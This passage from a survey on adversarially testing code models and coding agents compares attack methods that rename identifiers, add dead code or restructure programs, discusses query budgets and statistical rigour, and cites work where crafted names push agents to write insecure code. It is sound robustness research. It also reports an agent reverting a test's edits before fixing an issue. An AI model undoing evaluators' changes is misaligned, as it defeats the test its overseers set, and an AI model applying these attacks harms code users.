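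Strike succeeded more often than ALERT and BeamAttack on clone detection and code summarization, with fewer queries. It also succeeded more often than CODA on clone detection but used more queries, so these figures don't show which of the two would do better with equal budgets. ALERT stopped sooner than the other methods on vulnerability detection, so its low success rate there doesn't show how it would compare with an equal budget either.

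In vulnerability detection, Strike succeeded more often than CODA and used fewer queries against Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a small model from 2024. Strike succeeded on 99.96% of functions with an average of 806 queries, while CODA succeeded on 96.18% with an average of 1,549.

### Seven searches over the same names

Unlike these experiments, *Variable Renaming-Based Adversarial Test Generation for Code Model* (Wen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) separates a method's search from its choice of names. It compares seven search algorithms using the same candidate names, then repeats the experiment with random strings as names. The attacks target CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5 on clone detection, vulnerability detection, authorship attribution, and recognising which problem a program solves. In the table, RNNS and CodeAttack refer only to those methods' search procedures, and PWVS is a greedy search that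 remeasures the variables after each replacement.

| Search | Natural names | Queries | Random strings | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 45.1% | 249 | 45.7% | 61 |
| RNNS | 45.8% | 263 | 45.6% | 64 |
| PWVS | 46.1% | 314 | 46.2% | 126 |
| Beam | 46.1% | 439 | 47.1% | 103 |
| CodeAttack | 46.0% | 1,346 | 23.6% | 165 |
| Genetic | 49.3% | 1,552 | 53.2% | 1,287 |
| MHM | 38.0% | 1,775 | 45.6% | 740 |
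| Random | | | 26.2% | 8 |

The query counts here are the printed ones divided by 100, because Wen and colleagues seem to have multiplied them by 100 along with the percentages. They print an average of 177,469 queries for MHM, but it ran for at most 100 rounds, which would take at most 3,000 queries at the usual 30 names per round.

With natural names, five of the seven searches had success rates within about one percentage point of each other. The genetic algorithm did better, gaining about four successes per 100 programs over greedy search, but it made 1,300 more queries per program, or more than 31,000 for each extra success. The gain was also unreliable. On vulnerability detection, the genetic algorithm succeeded more often than greedy search against GraphCodeBERT (75.9% to 58.0%) but less often against CodeBERT (41.1% to 54.6%).

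MHM was the most successful method in Du and colleagues' comparison, but here it ranked last with natural names and matched greedy search only when both used random strings. Its earlier lead probably came more from unrestricted names and a large budget than from its sampling rule.

Wen and colleagues also changed the order in which beam search tried the variables. The search succeeded on 46.1% of programs when it used masking to rank variables by importance, and on 45.9% with a random order, which took 17% more queries. The most thorough ranking, which tested replacement names again after every edit, raised the success rate to 47.4% but needed 1,615 queries.

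Changing the candidate names had a larger effect. Wen and colleagues chose a third set of names that kept the embedding of the whole program close to the original's. This set raised greedy search's success rate from 45.1% to 51.0%, but it had up to 90 names per variable instead of 30, so part of the gain may come from its size. Three developers flagged 21% to 35% of these programs as having abnormal names, compared with 6% to 10% for the ordinary natural names and at least 97% for random strings.

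An average success rate also doesn't show which programs a search succeeds on. On vulnerability detection with natural names, MHM and beam search each succeeded on about 62% of functions, but running both raised this to 81.6%. Even a search that ranks last can therefore be worth running alongside another.

### Why rankings disagree

Three of the four methods compared with Strike can only rename identifiers, so Strike's lead reflects its wider set of edits as well as its search. Duan and colleagues also ran each of the four with its recommended settings, which kept to the original designs but gave the methods different budgets.

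Some results are missing from their table for practical reasons. ITGen's public code handles only clone detection, CODA needs labelled examples of other classes and so can't be used on code summarization, and BeamAttack's code depends on preprocessed data that doesn't exist for the vulnerability task. Omitting a method can make the leader's advantage look larger than it is. For example, the appendix to *HogVul* reports that ITGen had a 96.25% success rate against CodeT5 on Devign, not far below the 97.91% that Strike achieved against the same model in its own vulnerability test.

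Cost and limited access to models also leave gaps in the evidence. Štorek and colleagues used guided search on GPT-4.1, whose output probabilities they could see, and unguided search on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose probabilities they couldn't. The success rates on HumanEval+ were 81.8% and 92.0%, respectively. Because each model was tested with only one type of search, we can't tell from these rates which model is weaker or which search is better.

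Most of these studies also come from teams testing their own methods. BeamAttack beat ALERT in all 18 of Du and colleagues' experiments, but ALERT beat BeamAttack on both tasks on which Duan and colleagues compared them. *Iterative Generation of Adversarial Example for Deep Code Models* reports relative gains for ITGen of 48% over ALERT and 70% over BeamAttack, but in Duan and colleagues' clone-detection test the gains were only 16% and 46%. Different tasks and models may explain much of these discrepancies, but a method's designers also know how to tune it, and they choose the tasks it is tested on. CODA's lead over ALERT is more convincing because it appeared both in its designers' experiments and in those of a team promoting a rival method.

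Small differences in success rate can be due to chance. Štorek and colleagues ran their search five times on a small benchmark, trying to make a model write insecure code. Against DeepSeek Coder 33B, guided search succeeded 64.0% of the time and unguided search 66.7%, with standard deviations of 3 to 4 percentage points, so a single run could have put either one first.

### When a high success rate means little

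Strike's 98.5% success rate on vulnerability detection is due more to the detectors than to Strike. Before any attack, they were right on only about 64% of the test functions, and Strike changed all but about 20 of CodeBERT's 1,742 correct answers. It changed 99.2% of the correct "vulnerable" answers to "safe" and 98.5% of the correct "safe" answers to "vulnerable", so it wasn't exploiting a bias towards one label.

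A detector that guessed at random, and guessed again after every edit, would behave in much the same way. It would be right half the time at the start, and ten edits would change its answer at least once with a probability of 99.9%. These detectors are only slightly better than random guessing, and a search that makes several hundred queries has many chances to change their answers. ALERT succeeded on 50.5% of functions against this CodeBERT detector but on only 4.2% against Du and colleagues' detector, which was 98.7% accurate on a different dataset. The two datasets differ in more than difficulty, but the choice of detector clearly can matter more than the choice of method. Methods are also hard to compare when their success rates are near 100%.

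Both groups count an attack on a summary as successful when the new summary has a BLEU-4 score of zero, but a correct paraphrase can also score zero. Suppose the reference summary for `countAbove` is "returns the number of values above the limit", and the model first writes "returns the number of values above a limit". After a renaming, it writes "counts the values that exceed a limit". The new summary is still correct, but it counts as a failure of the model because it shares no four consecutive words with the reference. Strike makes this more likely by choosing edits that lower the score. Du and colleagues conclude that models are less robust when they generate text than when they classify code, but the loose criterion may explain part of that difference.

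### Do stronger attacks make better training data?

Duan and colleagues also compared what models learn from each method's test inputs. They split each test set in two, attacked the first half and added the results to the training data. They then attacked the second half and kept the successful inputs as a fixed test for the fine-tuned models. The table gives averages over the three models for one such test on each of two tasks.

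| Source of the extra training data | Vulnerabilities: accuracy on Strike's inputs | Summaries: BLEU-4 on ALERT's inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Strike | 68.62% | 13.64 |
| CODA | 55.36% | not run |
| BeamAttack | not run | 13.56 |
| ALERT | 50.84% | 12.93 |

The detectors trained on Strike's inputs have an advantage in the first column because the test inputs come from the same method. Duan and colleagues report that these detectors also did best on inputs from CODA and ALERT. The detectors trained on ALERT's inputs scored close to the 50% expected from guessing between two labels, so they learned almost nothing useful for this test. For summaries, Strike's advantage over BeamAttack was less than a tenth of a point. On clone detection, models trained on Strike's inputs scored around 90% on Strike's test, compared with averages of 77.69% for those trained on ITGen's inputs and 75.06% for those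 trained on BeamAttack's, though some models trained on another method's inputs did best on tests made with that method.

Tian and colleagues had earlier run a similar test and also found that their own method, CODA, produced the most useful training inputs overall. Training on CODA's inputs corrected 62% of the errors that CARROT had found, 66% of ALERT's and 74% of CODA's own. In five cases, training on ALERT's or CARROT's inputs worked better, which they attributed to the similarity between training and test inputs from the same method.

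Testing on a fixed set of inputs also makes the training look more effective than it is. Wen and colleagues trained models on inputs from a greedy search that used natural names. On inputs generated before the training, of types that had previously succeeded, the success rate fell from 46.3% to 22.8%. When they ran the search again on the retrained models, allowing it to look for new names, it succeeded on 39.0% of programs.

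### The families side by side

The next table lists the main families of method. Each success rate appears beside a competing method's rate from the same experiment, because rates in different rows aren't comparable. The query counts for `countAbove` are upper limits under each method's usual settings, unless otherwise noted.

| Family | Access | Queries on `countAbove` | Allowed edits | Best comparable success |
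|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based | Weights | Computing equal to about 65 queries | Renaming, inserted names | DAMP 94.0%, random names 65.9% |
| Greedy and beam search | Scores | 305 for greedy | Renaming | Beam 46.1%, genetic 49.3% |
| Reference-guided | Labels and training data | Depends on the reference programs | Renaming, structure | CODA 24.6%, ALERT 17.9% |
| Sampling | Scores | 3,000 for MHM | Renaming | MHM 57.8%, WIR-Random 38.8% |
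| Evolutionary | Scores | 2,034 for ALERT | Mostly renaming | Genetic 49.3%, greedy 45.1% |
| Learning within one program | Scores | 1,880 for RNNS | Renaming | ITGen 20.7%, ALERT 17.9% |
| Trained policy | Scores or labels | Few, after a long training run | A fixed list | No matched success rate |
| Language-model proposals | Scores | 630 for Strike's renaming, plus its structural stages | Renaming, dead code, structure, order | Strike 35.5%, CODA 24.6% |
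| Transfer | A surrogate's weights | 1 on the target | Renaming, inserted text | Optimised comment 91.5%, random comment 13.2% |

### Plotting success against budget

Each rate in the table describes one budget, usually the default. A tester with a different budget needs to know how success grows with the number of queries. If $q(x)$ is the number of queries a method makes before its first success on program $x$, and is infinite when the method fails, then the success rate at budget $B$ is

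$$S(B) = \frac{|\{x \in X : q(x) \le B\}|}{|X|}$$

Suppose methods A and B are tested on the same ten programs, with a limit of 2,000 queries per program. Method A succeeds on four of them, after 20, 40, 60 and 90 queries, while method B succeeds on seven, after 300, 500, 700, 900, 1,200, 1,500 and 1,900.

| Budget per program | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 40% | 40% |
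| 2,000 | 40% | 70% |

A paper that reported only the final rates would rank B first, although a tester with 100 queries per program should choose A.

Average query counts can mislead in the other direction. If only successful searches are counted, A averages 53 queries and B averages 1,000, so B appears to need 19 times as many. If failed searches are included, each using all 2,000 queries, the averages are 1,221 and 1,300. Failed searches can use many queries in practice. In one clone-detection example from Duan and colleagues, Strike succeeded after 152 queries, while its four rivals failed after between 674 and 2,783. An average over successes would leave out those four searches, whereas a curve counts them as failures at every query budget.

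Drawing the curve takes no extra queries, because the tester only has to record when each search first succeeds. For a method such as Strike, the budget should also include calls to the language model.

The same plot should include a random search run to the same limit. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, random strings succeeded on 26.2% of programs with about 8 queries each, while greedy search succeeded on 45.7% with 61. Because greedy search also used about 53 more queries per program, these results don't show how much of the improvement came from the search method.

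## How can reasoning models and coding agents be tested?

The greedy search on `countAbove` runs a small classifier up to 305 times, which takes little time on the tester's own machine. The same search is far more expensive with reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, and with coding agents, which read files, run commands and edit code over many steps. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 Pro* page, some requests take several minutes, and the price is $21 per million input tokens and $168 per million output tokens. At those prices, 305 requests with 5,000 input tokens and 10,000 output tokens each would cost about $540.

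An agent's cost also depends on its framework, the program that controls what the model sees and which tools it can use. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. At list prices, the same job with the same model cost $0.08 a run in a framework called pi and $1.86 in Claude Code, mostly because the provider could reuse more of pi's earlier input.

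The tester may also lose access to scores. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*, GPT-5.2 returns token probabilities only when its reasoning is off. When a reasoning model does return them, the probability of its final answer depends on the particular reasoning it generated first, so that probability is a poor substitute for $p(y \mid x)$. Tests of agents usually record only whether the final code passes the project's tests, so each run gives a single pass or fail.

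A coding agent can fix an issue on one run and fail on the next, even with the same setup. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran each of their agents ten times on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real GitHub issues that an agent has to fix. An agent's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to zero, which should make a model always pick its most likely next token, didn't remove the variation, because rounding and the way servers batch requests also affect the output. Two runs at temperature zero began with the same 93 tokens, then one continued with "search" and the other with "check". Only the run that continued with "check" fixed the issue.

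An agent has a probability of success $s(x)$ on each version $x$ of a task, and the effect of transforming $x$ into $x'$ is $s(x) - s(x')$. A single run on each version can't measure this difference.

### Failures that any search will find

Suppose an agent solves a task 70% of the time, and a tester runs it once on each of 20 harmless variants. The chance of at least one failure is

$$1 - 0.7^{20} = 0.9992$$

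A search that stops at the first failure would need only 3.3 runs on average and would almost always report a weakness, even though none of the edits had any effect. Even a more reliable agent, with a 95% success rate, has a 64% chance of failing at least once in 20 runs.

Testers of classifiers start from programs that the model gets right, but one correct run is not enough to select a starting task for an agent, because the agent may fail the same task on another run without any edits. Bjarnason and colleagues found that DeepSWE-preview, an open model, solved 52.9% of tasks in one framework at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% in all five. So it also failed at least once on about 71% of the tasks it solved.

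Filtering can exaggerate a drop for the same reason. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution*, Haroon, Khan and Gulzar (2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to write tests for short programs. They kept only programs for which every generated test passed, then made harmless edits and asked for new tests. The pass rate fell from 100% to 79%. But the filter guaranteed the 100%, and a second set of tests for the unchanged programs might also have scored lower. Generating that second set and using its pass rate as the baseline would show how much of the drop comes from the edits.

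### Reruns, fresh confirmation and paired tests

A tester can estimate the agent's success rate on each version by rerunning the agent, but this takes many runs. The tester needs about 90 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 70% to 50% at the usual 5% significance level, and about 350 of each for a drop from 70% to 60%. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran six combinations of agent and model 52 times each and found that the weaker combination came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time in comparisons based on three runs.

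Fewer repetitions are enough for an average over a whole benchmark. If an agent's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ points, the number of runs needed to detect a difference of $\delta$ points is roughly

$$n \approx 16\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

for each version. Bjarnason and colleagues found a typical $\sigma$ of 1.5 on the 500 tasks, so a difference of two points takes about nine complete runs of the benchmark and a difference of one point takes about 36.

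Rerunning variants during a search doesn't solve the selection problem. If the tester runs each of the 20 harmless variants five times, there is a 97% chance that at least one will succeed no more than twice. That variant appears to have cut the success rate from 70% to 40% or lower. The tester should therefore run the selected variant again and count only the new results. A harmless variant will average 70% on these runs, while a damaging one will stay low.

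A paired test compares the two versions task by task, so that differences in difficulty between tasks don't blur the result. For models that answer each question once, a common choice is McNemar's test. It ignores questions with the same result on both versions and counts those that went from right to wrong, $b$, and from wrong to right, $c$. If the edits have no effect, the two counts should be about equal. The test statistic is

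$$\frac{(b - c)^2}{b + c}$$

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. With 60 losses and 40 gains it is 4.0, just enough. The attack success rate would count the 60 losses and ignore the 40 gains.

*SWE-Shift* (2026) uses an even closer pairing for agents. It saves an agent's state partway through a task and continues from that point twice, once with a change and once without, so everything before that point is the same in both runs.

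### Random rewrites of SWE-bench tasks

Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *A Jagged Frontier*, applied random transformations to whole repositories, using 28 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 26 from the harder SWE-bench Pro. They tested Qwen 3.6-27B, Claude Opus 4.5, MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K2.5, each in two frameworks. The first, mini-SWE agent, gives the model only a command line. The second, OpenCode, adds tools for searching and editing, and can hand parts of a task to subagents.

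Each variant combined three of 14 transformations, which included renaming local variables, swapping `if` and `else` branches, and adding dead code. To check the transformations, the researchers applied each one wherever possible in three projects with about 43,000 tests in total, and no test result changed.

For each task, they ran the agent 20 times on the original repository and once on each of 20 variants. Running each variant only once is efficient when the goal is to estimate the average effect. If a tester divides $R$ runs into $K$ runs per variant, the variance of the estimated success rate is

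$$\frac{K\sigma_V^2 + \nu}{R}$$

where $\sigma_V^2$ measures how much the true success rate differs between variants and $\nu$ is the average randomness of a single run. Suppose $\sigma_V^2 = 0.02$, $\nu = 0.19$ and $R = 20$. Running 20 variants once each gives a standard error of 10.2 points, while running four variants five times each gives 12.0. The disadvantage of single runs is that they can't show which variants are hard.

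The table averages the results over the four models.

| Benchmark | Framework | Solved without edits | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | mini-SWE agent | 89.1% | 1.3 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenCode | 81.2% | 1.9 points |
| SWE-bench Pro | mini-SWE agent | 76.4% | 1.9 points |
| SWE-bench Pro | OpenCode | 79.3% | 3.7 points |

The success rate fell in 13 of the 16 combinations of model, framework and benchmark, and in six of them the 95% confidence interval excluded zero. If the edits had no effect, fewer than one of the 16 intervals would be expected to exclude zero, so the effect is real. It is also small, since the largest drop was 6.7 points, for Opus in mini-SWE agent on SWE-bench Pro.

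The models' robustness rankings changed with the framework. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen lost 0.2 points in mini-SWE agent, the smallest drop of the four models, but 5.5 points in OpenCode, the largest. MiniMax lost 2.7 points in mini-SWE agent and 0.5 in OpenCode. The rankings also depended on the benchmark, since Opus lost the most in mini-SWE agent on SWE-bench Pro but the least in OpenCode. Some of these changes may be due to chance. Each average for SWE-bench Verified compares two sets of 560 runs, with a margin of error of up to about four points, so models that differ by a point or two can easily switch ranks.

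Results for single tasks are much less certain. Of the 432 comparisons, only 14 had an interval that excluded zero, and chance alone could produce about that many. Three tasks account for about two thirds of Opus's 6.7-point drop, but one task also became 55 points easier for MiniMax in OpenCode. A tester would need fresh runs before presenting any of these tasks as a proven weakness.

The edits also raised the average cost of runs that solved the task in all eight combinations on SWE-bench Verified, by 4.0% to 22.9%. A tester who can't see probabilities might use cost as a finer signal than success or failure. Step counts are less dependable because Opus in mini-SWE agent took about 20% fewer steps on the edited repositories but still cost more.

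An agent can also undo the edits that a test makes to the code. Some variants contained decoys, which were unused strings or methods that matched words in the issue. When there were too many decoys, agents often noticed them and reset the repository. In one run, MiniMax found the transformations in the latest commit and reverted them before fixing the issue. Testers should therefore keep the edits out of the visible commit history and check that they are still in place after the run.

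### Newer models and familiar repositories

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models on SWE-bench Verified with heavier rewriting. They reworded the issue, renamed files and identifiers throughout the repository, reordered definitions and rewrote code near the bug. All four drops in performance were statistically significant.

| Model | Original | All changes | Renaming alone |
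|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 37.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 40.4% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | not run |

(Gemini's figures cover only the 300 tasks that the models seemed most likely to have memorised.)

Renaming causes most of the drop in performance, as it did with the small classifiers, but perhaps for a different reason. Chen, Yang and colleagues argue that the models had seen these public repositories in training and used familiar names to navigate them. On 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release, the model's success rate was 17.3% (19 tasks) both with and without the changes. This supports their explanation, but with so few successes the experiment could easily have missed a drop of several percentage points.

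*SWE-Shift* tests more recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Models that succeeded under unchanged conditions often failed when conditions changed mid-task. But those changes are relevant to the task, so the results don't show how the models handle equivalent code.

### GPT-5.2 on new inputs and rewritten programs

CruxEval is a benchmark that asks a model to predict the output of a short Python function for a given input. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (Spiess, Devanbu and Barr, 2026) changed the inputs and the programs in separate experiments. A new input usually changes the correct output, so the researchers ran the code to find it. The rewritten programs still return the original output for the original input.

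| Model | Original inputs | New inputs | Original programs | New structure | New variable names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.1% | 79.6% | 99.2% | 76.4% | 75.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 96.8% | 96.6% | 97.2% | 87.9% | 93.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.1% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 95.8% | 98.4% |

In the input experiment, which used 684 programs with ten new inputs each, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell by 19.5 percentage points. The margin of error is about three points, even if the ten inputs for a program count as one observation. In the program experiment, the model's accuracy fell by 22.8 points with new structure and 23.5 points with new names. Both drops are significant under McNemar's test ($p < 0.001$), as are both of GPT-5 Nano's. Gemini's drop is significant for structure but not for names.

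These results are for GPT-5.2 with reasoning off, because Spiess and colleagues used the default settings and OpenAI's guide gives the default reasoning effort as "none". The researchers suggest that GPT-5 Nano did better because compressing a model can make it less prone to overfitting. A simpler possibility is that GPT-5 Nano reasoned before answering and GPT-5.2 didn't. Running GPT-5.2 at several levels of reasoning effort would test this.

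The effect of changing the inputs also depends on the prompt. When Spiess and colleagues asked the models to track types and exceptions as well, GPT-5.2 scored 76.2% on the original inputs and 76.0% on the new ones. The gap disappeared because the score on the original inputs fell. Changing the inputs, the structure, the names or the prompt each brought GPT-5.2 down to between 75% and 80%. One explanation is that it had memorised many of the published answers and recalled them only when the whole question resembled the published version. In that case, about 76% is a better estimate of its ability without reasoning than 99%.

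### How much random edits can miss

Mahmud and colleagues describe their random variants as a lower bound on the damage that a guided search could do. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NameTrap*, give some idea of how large the difference can be. They renamed identifiers in Python files and measured how often coding agents introduced a particular type of security flaw when completing those files. The table averages the results over six agents, all running Qwen-3.5-27B.

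| New names | Average rate of the targeted flaw |
|---|---|
| Designed to encourage the flaw | 31.1% |
| Random | 11.8% |
| Neutral | 6.6% |

Designed names produced the targeted flaw more often than random ones with every agent. Aider had by far the highest rate, 56.0%, but without it the averages for designed and random names would still be 26.1% and 10.2%. The comparison with unchanged files is less reliable because Chang and colleagues kept only files that had produced no targeted flaw in ten attempts, then reported the rate for those files as zero. A file with a 10% chance of producing the flaw would pass that screen 35% of the time, so some of the flaws after neutral or random renaming may have nothing to do with the names.

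### Using a small number of runs

Random sampling needs no scores and estimates the average effect without bias, but it can miss a rare, damaging variant. Suppose one of 40 variants lowers an agent's success rate from 70% to 20% and the other 39 are harmless. The average falls by only 1.25 points. If the tester runs each variant once, the agent will also fail on about 12 of the harmless ones.

A search in two stages can find the damaging variant:

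1. Run each variant four times and keep those that fail at least three times. This takes 160 runs. The damaging variant has an 82% chance of staying in, along with about three harmless ones.
2. Ignore those results and run each remaining variant 20 more times, for a total of about 80 runs. Report any variant that succeeds eight times or fewer. The damaging variant meets this criterion 99% of the time, and a harmless one 0.5% of the time.

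The 240 runs would cost about $19 at pi's price per run and $446 at Claude Code's. Staged testing works here because the damage is severe. The first stage would usually eliminate a variant that only lowered success from 70% to 60%.

A tester can save money by running the first stage on a cheaper surrogate and only the second on the target, as is done when transferring inputs between classifiers. Mahmud and colleagues' results suggest running the surrogate and the target in the same framework, since a model could be robust in one framework and fragile in another. Even then, many variants may not transfer, because none of the 54 tasks became harder in all eight combinations of model and framework. If nothing transfers, the tester has learned little about the target and should use the remaining runs for random variants or a direct search.
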